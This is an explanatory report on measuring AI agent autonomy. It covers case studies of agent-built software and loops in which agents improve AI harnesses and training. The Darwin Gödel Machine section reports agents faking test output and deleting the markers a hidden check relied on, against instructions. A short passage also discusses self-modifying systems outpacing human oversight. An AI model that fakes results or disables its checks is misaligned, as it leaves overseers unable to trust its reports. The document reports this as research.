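# How far AI systems design or change software and organisations on their own, and how their autonomy is measured

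## What does it mean for an AI system to build or change something on its own?

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. An AI model chooses each action based on the result of the last one. Companies and researchers use agents to write software, revise the tools that agents run on, carry out parts of AI research and occasionally run small businesses. Accounts of this work often describe it as autonomous, or as something the AI did on its own. That can mean that no person helped while the agent ran, that no person had to give permission, or that no person chose the goal, and each claim needs different evidence.

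Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed how researchers evaluate agents and found no standard definition of "agent". Two leading AI companies also define the word differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own steps and tool use. A program that stops for a person's permission before every step could still meet Anthropic's definition.

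### Model, harness and agent

Suppose a shop's invoicing program adds sales tax twice whenever a customer uses a discount code, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is the trained AI system, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. It cannot open the invoicing program's files or run the program on its own. The harness is the software around the model, written by people or by AI, that gives it tools, memory, tests and a control loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" only for the software that runs the loop and calls the added tools and memory a "scaffold". This distinction matters little when judging who did the work, because people can direct the agent's work through either one.

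*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the developer types the request, the harness adds it to the end of a much longer text containing general instructions for the model, a list of tools, a description of which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions the user has saved, and the agent's current folder. The model then returns either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the program's files. For a tool request, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends everything back to the model. In the invoice case, the model might next request the file that computes tax, then an edit to two lines, then a run of the program's tests. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool request. One instruction from a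 user can lead to hundreds of these cycles, and when the text grows too long for the model to take in, the harness replaces it with a condensed version.

The model picks the edit, but the harness determines what the model can see, which actions it can take and where it has to stop.

### Capability, granted autonomy and authority

Capability is what a system can do. Granted autonomy is how far people let it act without asking them. Authority is the right to make a decision. The invoice agent may be able to find the fault, repair it and install the new version in the live shop. Its settings may let it edit files freely but require a person's consent before it installs anything. The shop's owner has the right to decide how the shop charges its customers, whatever the agent can do or its settings allow.

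*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that employees often need approval for work they are fully able to do. The researchers work at the oil company ExxonMobil and describe two systems there that are deliberately allowed to do less than they can. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could carry a repair through from diagnosis to execution, but a person must approve consequential steps because a badly judged repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could take some actions under supervision, but the company only lets it advise because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

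Authority needs a separate term from permission because an agent can have permission to do things it has no authority to do. Reid and colleagues use "principal" for the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts and who answers for its actions. If a developer gives the invoice agent an administrator's password, the agent can delete customer records without asking anyone, even though nobody entitled to order the deletion has done so. Laws and company policies can also determine what authority an agent has. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) gives European data protection law and the EU's AI Act as examples of rules that can reserve decisions for people. Low autonomy in such a setting keeps a decision with someone accountable for it and is not evidence that the system lacks ability.

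### Does autonomy follow from capability?

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy, the extent to which it is designed to operate without its user's involvement, separately from its capability. In their example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and the model, tools, computer and request stay the same throughout. In one version, the user decides what to search for, reads the reports and analyses the data, while the agent suggests search terms and writes summaries on demand. In another, the agent plans the research, downloads the data, writes the analysis code and delivers a finished report, and the user can only watch a log or switch it off. The roles in between make up one of several numbered scales of autonomy. A weak system can also have high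 autonomy if the job is simple enough. For example, an agent with only a calculator could process sums in the background all day with nobody watching.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026) likewise treats autonomy as depending on how people configure a system, not on the tools it has. Changing the settings is enough to raise it, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced such a change for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The old default asked the user to approve each action. From August 14, new sessions would by default send actions to an automated check, and would return to manual approval only after the check blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

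One objection to separating autonomy from capability is that the two rise together in practice. Feng and colleagues concede that capability can influence autonomy, and Zheng and colleagues treat capability as an upper limit on the autonomy an organisation should consider. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) recommends reducing human intervention in stages as agents prove consistent, so that more reliable agents get more autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of the company's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session (human acts, such as a correction or a stop, that change what the agent does) fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

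Supervision can also loosen without anyone deciding to loosen it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people find it harder to intervene reliably as systems become more capable, partly because agents act and produce outputs faster than users can review them. Anthropic's figures fit this argument. Among outside customers' agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

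However, the same study gives grounds for distinguishing the two. The longest 0.1% of stretches for which Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady, without the jumps at each new model release that would be expected if capability alone drove it, and Anthropic concluded that users were giving its models less latitude than the models could handle. The stretches shortened somewhat after mid-January, during a period when the number of users doubled. The figures are rough and come from one company's products, and Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, but they suggest that users' habits matter as well as the quality of the model.

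The objection does not refute Feng and colleagues' claim, because the claim is about what developers can choose and the objection is about what they and their users tend to choose. But this tendency makes reports harder to interpret, since fewer interventions may reflect either a better model or more trusting users. A formal limit on autonomy may also do very little to restrain an agent. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money unaided with one that needs a user's approval along the way, and observe that the two pose similar risks if approval takes only a click.

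### Five tasks, and who does them

We can describe a piece of work more exactly by dividing it into five tasks and asking who did each. Setting the goal means deciding what result is wanted and what would count as done. Planning means choosing an approach and breaking it into steps. In software, doing the work means writing code and running commands. Checking means finding out whether the result meets the goal. Approving means accepting the result and letting it take effect, which requires authority as well as ability.

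The invoice repair could come about in at least three ways, all ending with the same two changed lines.

| Task | Developer directs the repair | Developer hands over the repair | Agent maintains the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Developer picks the fault | Developer forwards a customer's complaint | Agent picks the fault from an error log |
| Planning | Developer finds the cause and prescribes the change | Agent finds the cause and chooses the change | Agent finds the cause and chooses the change |
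| Doing the work | Agent edits two lines | Agent edits two lines | Agent edits two lines |
| Checking | Developer writes and runs a test | Agent runs tests, developer reads the change | Agent runs tests that people wrote earlier |
| Approving | Developer installs the new version | Developer installs the new version | Company rule installs any change that passes the tests |

"AI fixed the bug" is true in every column, though in the first the agent did little more than type. In the last, no person took part in the repair, but people had earlier told the agent to keep the error log clear and had written the rule about installation.

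Everyday use has mostly looked like a mixture of the first two columns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, using a model to list the meaningful decisions in each and attribute them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, including what to build and what counted as done, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Users' expertise seems to have mattered. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, against 28 to 33% for users at an intermediate level or above. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, but this was not an experiment, and other differences between users may explain the gap. The study also left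 out sessions that ran without a user present, where people presumably direct least.

### Less visible human direction

Human direction is anything people supply that shapes the result, including goals, plans, hints, corrections, tests, or a choice among outputs. The log of a run contains corrections typed during it, but often not direction given before or after, and a report can omit that direction without stating anything false.

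Someone who writes tests for an agent is giving it this sort of direction. A test that reproduces the double tax defines the goal exactly, since the repair counts as done when the test passes. The agent can run the test repeatedly to check its work, and the test may even point to the faulty part of the program. An agent that starts from a customer's vague complaint has a harder job than one that starts from a failing test, although both may finish with the same edit.

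People who build the harness can put a plan into it. A general coding harness contains nothing about invoices, but the model receives the user's standing instructions along with the request, and a developer may have noted in those instructions months ago which file holds the tax rules. A harness built for one job can contain far more of the plan. In ExxonMobil's advisory system, a supervising component follows an established workflow and passes each question to a single specialist agent. This is one reason Zheng and colleagues rated it less capable than the data-repair system, whose agents chain several steps toward a goal. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) extends the point to large groups of agents. Many trading programs interact on financial exchanges, but where they have little autonomy, any collective pattern they produce follows from their designers' choices.

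People also choose the task, and may choose one they know suits the system. Software is a favourable choice. Reid and colleagues call it the exception among fields of work, because a program can verify the output and errors surface quickly. They say agents struggle more in law, where checking takes a qualified practitioner, and in long-range planning, where early errors compound. Within software, a developer who has seen an agent repair arithmetic faults well and timing faults badly can pick an arithmetic fault for the demonstration.

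Restarting failed runs raises the chance that at least one will succeed. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that repairs a fault one time in five will therefore produce at least one good repair in ten attempts about 89% of the time. Restarting also involves checking, because a person, or a test that a person wrote, must recognise the failed runs and stop them.

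Publishing only the best result similarly misleads readers. A developer who runs an agent ten times and shows only the neatest repair has used human judgement to select it, and has left out the number of attempts, which readers need to work out a success rate. This selection can also happen without any intent to mislead. If fifty teams try an ambitious project and only the one that succeeds writes about it, its account may be completely accurate but still give a poor idea of what the agent usually does.

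It is fairer to compare systems by their unaided capability, meaning what an agent achieves when people give it the task and then no further help. People can still direct the agent through the tests and harness they supply at the start, so a figure for unaided capability needs a description of both. Experiments that remove one of these at a time can then show how much the result depended on it.

### Relevance to catastrophic risk

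How tasks are divided between people and an AI system also affects the risk of catastrophic harm, meaning harm to whole societies or to humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that a system that chooses its own intermediate steps and continues without approval has more opportunities to turn an instruction into a series of consequential actions. If such a system could also build other AI systems, or alter the software it runs on, changes could come faster than people could understand them, and a fault or an unwanted aim could pass through many versions before anyone noticed. Reid and colleagues already count agents that outpace human reviewers among the risk factors in ordinary business use. A system that depends on an expert to choose its approach and correct its mistakes cannot yet outpace people in this way. How dangerous a system is depends on more than its capability,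 since a very capable one may work under close supervision, and restrictions on access or a reliable means of interruption can limit what a more autonomous one does.

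## How much of a large software project can AI agents build, and what do people still do?

Since late 2025, small teams have used AI agents to write programs of a hundred thousand to several million lines, often without a person typing any of the code. According to the accounts of these projects, agents wrote nearly all the code. The accounts are less clear about who planned, checked and approved the work, because people often did their part in advance by preparing tests and tools. Companies that sell AI models or coding tools carried out most of the projects below and chose what to publish, so the projects show what agents have achieved but not how often they succeed.

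### A C compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini reported in February 2026 that 16 agents had written one for the programming language C. The agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and the model charges came to just under $20,000, not counting Carlini's own time. The agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code in the language Rust. They had no internet access, and the compiler uses no outside code except Rust's standard library.

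Carlini required the compiler to work like GCC, an established free compiler, to support several kinds of processor and to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini also specified parts of the design, such as the internal form the compiler should translate a program into before optimising it, and left the agents to work out how to build them.

The harness was a simple loop that started each agent in an isolated environment with a copy of the code. When an agent finished a task, the loop started a new session for the next task. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, which kept the others from taking it. No agent coordinated the others, and each usually picked whichever problem seemed the most obvious one to work on next.

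Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Agents work on whatever problem the tests define, so a faulty test would have led them to solve the wrong one. Carlini collected existing test suites for compilers, wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs with the new compiler, watched for mistakes and wrote further tests to catch them. Near the end, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks to prevent this. Changing the tests partway through changed what the agents did next, so over the two weeks as a whole these changes were interventions. Carlini's description of the agents as working "without active human intervention" is accurate in the sense that nobody had to sit with them while they ran.

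The project got past its worst obstacle by using GCC, an existing compiler. At first the work divided easily, because each agent could take a different failing test. But compiling the Linux kernel was effectively one giant test, so all 16 agents hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and only the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share of the files correctly. If it failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault. This let different agents repair different faults at once. A person came up with this method, and it required a finished compiler that already did what the agents were trying to do.

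The new compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, along with large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It also has serious gaps. The code that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors must fit within 32 kilobytes, but the agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for that step. Its assembler and linker, which carry out the last stages of producing a program, were still faulty, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. Even with all its optimisations switched off, GCC produces more efficient programs than the new compiler. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking existing features.

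Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude models. Those before Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. This is evidence that the model mattered as well as the tests, although Carlini does not report whether the tests and harness stayed the same between attempts. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner thinks AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

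### A web browser

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran a similar experiment with far more agents. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Wilson Lin, January 2026) reports that hundreds of agents worked for close to a week on a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Lin doesn't give the cost. Across its experiments, Cursor used trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, while building the compiler took about two billion.

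Much of Lin's account describes failed ways of organising agents. Cursor first gave all agents equal status and let them claim tasks in a shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor then removed the locks and rejected any change based on an outdated version of the file. This was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks, made small, safe changes, and worked for long periods without progress.

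Carlini's agents also had equal status and claimed tasks through files, yet they produced a working compiler. The tests may explain the difference, because a compiler project with hundreds of separate failing tests offers each agent a clear and limited job, while nobody has divided up the work of building a browser in advance.

Cursor's solution was to give agents different roles. Planner agents explored the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Worker agents each completed one task without considering the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. Agents therefore did most of the detailed planning for the browser, but people had worked out the system of roles by trial and error. People also chose which model to use for each role and experimented extensively with the instructions, which Lin considers more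 important than the harness or the model. Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* says that models failed in predictable ways on long tasks during the browser experiment, and that the company built a custom harness to deal with these failures.

Outside developers disputed how much the agents had achieved. One question was whether the published code compiled, since code that does not compile cannot run. Lin's article reports the size of the code and refers to a screenshot of the browser, but contains no test results. *Analysis of Cursor's Claims About Long-Running Autonomous Coding Agents*, by a critic who writes as embedding-shape, argued that the company had implied success without enough evidence.

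At least one version of the browser ran. In comments reprinted in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison described a version that showed Google's homepage mostly correctly, but with a garbled tab name, wrongly styled buttons and a huge plus icon near the search button. This does not settle whether the version Cursor published compiled, because hundreds of agents were adding to one shared copy of the code and could have broken a working version within minutes. If the published version failed to compile, the worker and judge agents had not kept the program working, and checking was the weak point of the experiment.

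The other question was how much existing code the browser used. Free libraries can already do many of a browser's jobs, such as reading a page's markup or running its scripts. Agents that connect these libraries do useful work, but other people have designed the hardest parts. Lin calls the browser "from scratch", and so does Willison (2026) in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, but readers can't tell from that phrase which libraries either of them would count as an exception. The question does not arise for the compiler, because Carlini did not let the agents use outside libraries.

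Shortly before Cursor's announcement, Willison had predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029. He called existing conformance tests, which check whether a browser follows published web standards, "the cheat code" for such a project. A complete set of tests also proved useful in a later project. *Grit* (Chacon, 2026) describes how the company GitButler used agents to rewrite Git, the program most developers use to record changes to their code. The agents had an exact description of what the finished program should do before they began, because Git already had a full test suite, and the new version passes all of it.

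Cursor also used agents to replace the framework behind its own product's interface. The job took over three weeks and involved about 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The result passed the company's automatic checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. Review mattered more here than for a demonstration browser because paying customers would have noticed any faults.

### A product whose engineers wrote no code

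*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that prohibited its engineers from writing any code. The team began in late August 2025 with an empty repository, the store that holds a project's code and its history. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools, all written by the AI agent Codex. Three engineers directed the work at first, and seven did by the end. Hundreds of OpenAI staff have used the resulting product, which also has some outside testers. Lopopolo doesn't report the cost but estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. No second team built the product by hand for comparison.

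Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked the tools and structure they needed. Engineers broke large goals into smaller pieces and asked the agents to build them one at a time. When an agent failed, the engineers looked for what was missing from its environment and had Codex add it. For example, they let an agent start its own copy of the product, operate it through a browser and read its logs. The agent could then reproduce a fault and confirm a repair without a person's help. Some runs on a single task lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

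The engineers also wrote their preferences into the project as rules. One rule, enforced by automatic checks, divides each part of the product into fixed layers and limits which layers may depend on which others. When an agent breaks a rule, the error message includes instructions for fixing the mistake. An engineer who writes such a message once can direct thousands of later edits without further input, and a log of those edits would show no human correction. A commentary on the website of the software developer Martin Fowler, also titled *Harness Engineering*, describes harnesses as attempts to make explicit what experienced developers bring to their work, but adds that they can do this only up to a point.

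Over the five months the agents opened about 1,500 pull requests, which are proposed changes that can be reviewed before being merged into the main code. People may review these but do not have to. The team moved almost all reviewing to other agents, and agents often merge their own changes. By the time Lopopolo wrote, a single prompt could be enough for Codex to reproduce a reported fault, fix it, record a video of the fixed product, respond to reviews and merge the change. Lopopolo warns that this depends heavily on how the team built this repository.

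The agents copied patterns they found in the code, including bad ones, and the code's quality declined. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote down a set of principles and had agents regularly search for violations and propose fixes. A person could review most of these fixes in under a minute. The team does not know whether a program written entirely by agents will keep a coherent structure over several years.

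People still decided what to build. They set priorities, turned users' comments into criteria that a change had to meet, and judged the results. They stopped approving many individual changes, which Lopopolo justifies by arguing that correcting a mistake is less of a burden than waiting for a reviewer. That reasoning suits an internal product, but it would be harder to defend for software in which one bad change could cause lasting damage.

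### Lines of code as a measure

Line counts are a poor measure of all these projects. Cursor's browser has about ten times as many lines as Carlini's compiler, but it is not therefore ten times the achievement. Carlini found that models often write new code for something the program can already do, and gave one agent the job of merging the duplicates. Lopopolo's team sometimes had agents write their own version of a function that a free library already provided, because agents could inspect and test it more easily. Both habits add lines without adding features, and merging duplicates improves a program while making it shorter. A million lines indicated a great deal of labour when people typed all code by hand, but an agent can produce them in days. The same problem affects figures for the share of a company's code that AI writes, such as the more than 90% that Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues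 (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite for Anthropic. The programs that a compiler can build, or the tests it passes, are better evidence of what its makers have achieved.

### ArtCraft, after outsiders joined

The projects described so far each had one team in charge throughout. ArtCraft, a set of free applications that imitate commercial products such as Adobe Photoshop and Microsoft Word, started with a small team and agents but soon attracted hundreds of outside contributors. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) measured the project's first 12 days, from September 30, 2026. In that time it grew to 12 applications and 2.6 million lines of code, with 30,928 test functions. In the project's own plans, the applications had a median rating of 50% ready for real work, and all were listed as alpha-stage or earlier.

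Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch, researchers at the universities of Duisburg-Essen and Mainz in Germany, followed the project for longer. Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026) describes their December 2026 study, which covers the complete public records of 13 applications up to November 13. The records include commits (saved changes to the code), pull requests and fault reports. The core team produced the initial code almost entirely with agents, and outsiders then took over most of the work. Within six weeks, the first seven applications the team launched averaged about half a million lines of code and 300 commit authors.

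For comparison, Sobania and Briesch studied the ten most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub from each year between 2014 and 2020. Those 70 projects took about three years to reach 300 authors. Publicity may explain the difference as much as agents do. Outside activity rose only slightly when programmers' forums discussed ArtCraft, but after news sites covered it in October, activity tripled in four days, from about 500 to 1,500 commits and pull requests a day.

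Between 30% and 40% of all commits and pull requests were bug fixes, up to twice the share in the comparison projects when they began. Sobania and Briesch think this suggests that code from agents needs more repair. They also suggest that agents can do the simpler early work but people are needed for complex features and repairs. The first interpretation is plausible, but more faults are also found when a project has many users. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports over four million downloads of ArtCraft's release files in the first 12 days, and 2,075 outsiders who reported issues. Few new projects before 2020 can have had so many people looking for faults.

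The counting method may also affect the share of fixes. The study identified many bug fixes by their wording, such as a title beginning with "fix:", and counted every commit in a bug-fix pull request as a fix. If agents label their changes more consistently than programmers did a decade ago, the share would rise even if the code contained no more faults.

The suggestion that repairs require people has less support, because the study did not separate the fixes by who made them. In other projects, both people and agents repair agents' code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examined follow-up fixes to pull requests by coding agents. When an agent opened the fix, agents wrote an average of 87.4% of its commits, and in 76.4% of these cases they wrote all of them. Fixes that people opened contained almost no commits with signs of an agent. These figures do not show whether people or agents handle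 the harder faults.

### What commit records leave out

Sobania and Briesch classified a commit as an agent's if it carried some trace of one, such as an agent's name in the list of authors or a note that an agent had generated the code. An agent's commit with no such trace looks like a person's, so they treat all their figures for agents' share of the work as minimums. By October 12, nearly all contributions by the core team to the first seven applications had no trace of an agent. This result is very hard to interpret, because the team may have started writing code by hand or may have changed a setting that adds the agent's name.

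Other projects have had the same difficulty. The Linux kernel's developers asked contributors to label changes made with AI help, but removed the request in October 2026. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) reports that about 10% of commits in one development cycle carried the label, while actual use was "far more widespread", and that the maintainers concluded the label gave no reliable signal. Even an accurate label did not show whether AI had found the fault, written the repair or reviewed it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined contributions that open-source maintainers had rejected or marked as low-quality AI output. Contributors had disclosed AI use in only 14% of them. Some of the others may not have involved AI, since a few maintainers judged by intuition alone.

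A commit also records only the end of the work. If someone spends an hour explaining a design to an agent, the commit may list the agent as the author and leave no trace of that person's work. ArtCraft's records omit an even larger contribution from designers at Adobe and Microsoft, who had already decided what the products should do. Under the rules for ArtCraft's Photoshop imitation, one agent may operate Photoshop and describe how it behaves, but a different agent, which must not operate Photoshop, has to write the code. This keeps the project from copying Adobe's code, but the project still uses Adobe's decisions about features as its plan.

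Sobania and Briesch did not study reviewing, and the core team's size is unknown. By the study's definition, outside contributors lack the access needed to merge changes on GitHub, so they could use an agent to propose changes but needed someone with more authority to accept them. The project's rules on when agents must ask a person appear to have tightened. In October, its instructions told agents to work autonomously and to ask a person only about licensing, publishing or secrets. By December 7, the instructions for the Photoshop imitation required an agent to ask the person who assigned the task before taking any step that a new commit could not undo, including merging and approving changes.

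### Who did each task

| Project | Setting the goal | Planning | Doing the work | Checking | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Carlini | Carlini specified parts of the design, agents chose their next tasks | Agents | Tests that people wrote or selected, with GCC as a reference | Carlini published it as an experiment, not a replacement for GCC |
| Web browser | Cursor's staff | Planner agents, in a system of roles that people designed | Agents, with a disputed amount of existing code | Agents, including a judge | Cursor published it as an experiment |
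| OpenAI product | Engineers | Engineers at first, later agents for some whole features | Agents | Mostly agents, using people's rules and criteria | Often agents, with the team's permission |
| ArtCraft | Core team | Existing products settled many design decisions | Agents at first, then outsiders, many of them with agents | Tests and reviewers, in unknown proportions | People with merging rights |

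The projects show that agents can write several kinds of large, partly or fully working programs with little or no human typing. Agents have also taken over much of the detailed planning, such as choosing which fault to repair next, but people set the overall goal in every case.

Checking the agents' work went best where a reliable standard already existed. The compiler's agents had GCC and established test suites, and the agents that rewrote Git had the original's tests. The OpenAI product had no original to imitate, and its engineers had to turn users' comments into criteria and write rules about the code's structure as they went along. The product took three to seven people five months, compared with two weeks for one person on the compiler. This fits the idea that people have more to do when nobody has already defined a correct result. But the OpenAI team also started with an older model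 and had to satisfy real users, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the extra work.

OpenAI and Cursor chose to grant agents different amounts of autonomy in approving changes. OpenAI's engineers let agents merge changes to an internal product because mistakes were easy to correct, while Cursor wanted careful review of agents' changes to the product it sells.

The accounts give much less information about what agents can do unaided. Carlini, Lin and Lopopolo each describe improving the agents' environment after seeing them fail, and none reports a run in which the agents received only the original request. It is therefore unclear whether Carlini's agents would eventually have used GCC to divide up the kernel on their own, or would have kept overwriting one another's repairs.

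## Can AI systems redesign AI agents and improve AI training?

The agents in the last section wrote compilers, browsers and office software. Researchers have also set agents to work on AI itself, including the harnesses that agents run in, the code that trains models, and open research problems. This work could feed back on itself, because a better agent may also be better at improving agents. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, describes it as turning an AI system's gains into a greater ability to make further gains, and adds that repeated optimisation alone does not qualify.

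### The propose, score and keep loop

Most of these systems use the same basic algorithm. Suppose engineers want a faster program for sorting records. They put the existing program in an archive with its running time, and then start a loop:

1. The harness picks a program from the archive to build on.
2. A model reads the program and its score and proposes a change to the code.
3. An automatic evaluator runs the changed program, checks that it still sorts correctly and times it.
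4. The harness adds the new version to the archive with its score, or discards it if it fails.
5. The harness returns to the first step, until the money or time runs out.

The loop can try thousands of changes because nobody has to approve each one. However, people usually set the evaluator, the base model, the budget and the search procedure (the rules for which versions to keep and build on) in advance. The evaluator matters most because it defines the goal, as the tests did for the C compiler. If the evaluator times a sorting program only on short lists, the loop will find programs that sort short lists quickly.

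### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system starts with one simple coding agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files.

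In each round, the system picks a parent agent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few new agents. The parent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The agents rewrite only their harness, and the model never changes. Because rewriting the harness is a coding task, Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a better coding score is also better at improving itself.

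After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real open-source projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. Its SWE-bench score was about the same as that of the best open-source agent designed by people. The agents had added a tool for editing a few lines at a time, and had begun to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

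The researchers then ran ablations, experiments that remove one component to see how much the result depended on it. The Polyglot figures below come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| System always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
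| System keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The SWE-bench score rose by 19 points even when the starting agent made every change, which meant that no improvement could help produce the next one. Self-improvement therefore accounts for about 11 of the 30 points gained by the full system. The search procedure, which people designed and the agents could not edit, mattered at least as much. Always building on the best agent lowered the score by about ten points, and removing the archive eliminated nearly all the gain. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a ten-point gap on that benchmark is unlikely to be luck.

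The new harness also helped other models, though unevenly. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%. The harness that was evolved on Polyglot with an OpenAI model raised two Claude models' scores by just over one point each. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the second is weak evidence. They acknowledge that newer models need less elaborate harnesses for tests like these. Models have since come close to a perfect score on SWE-bench, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, so some of the discoveries may only have compensated for weaknesses in a 2024 model.

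The system also faked test results. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a successful test run when it had run no tests. Zhang and colleagues used the loop to try to stop this. They had the harness record a marker whenever an agent actually used a tool, and wrote a hidden check that looked for copies of the marker in the model's own text. One line of agents reached 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, such as filtering out invented tool use. Another reached a perfect score after only two changes by removing the markers that the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The invented test runs continued, but the evaluator could no longer detect them. Such cheating was more common when the agents could see the checking code.

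### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) applies the loop to any program whose results a computer can score. It uses a fast version of Google's Gemini model to generate many ideas and a stronger version to generate better ones. AlphaEvolve usually works on other programs rather than its own harness, but some of those programs help Google run and train its AI.

It discovered a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google put the new circuit into an upcoming version of its AI chip, the TPU. Finally, it found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which sped up that part of Gemini's code by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

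AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it sped up the training of its own underlying model. But the two figures imply that this multiplication took up only about 5% of training time, and even an instantaneous version would have saved only that much. To keep improving training, the system would need new bottlenecks to work on, each with its own evaluator.

By the following year, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, it had also found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast temporary memory, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The companies reported these successes themselves and didn't report how many attempts failed.

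The human work behind a run varies a lot. Google DeepMind set up most of its experiments on more than 50 open mathematical problems within hours, and AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution in 20% of them. Mathematical problems often come with an obvious score, such as how many spheres can touch a central one. In other fields, people have to work out what to measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Other researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and tried about 2,500 designs in one large run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) says they usually designed an environment, did a small run, found out why its results were worse on data held back for checking, and only then did a larger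 run. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that advice in the prompt can also significantly affect the final result.

### Systems that revise how they improve

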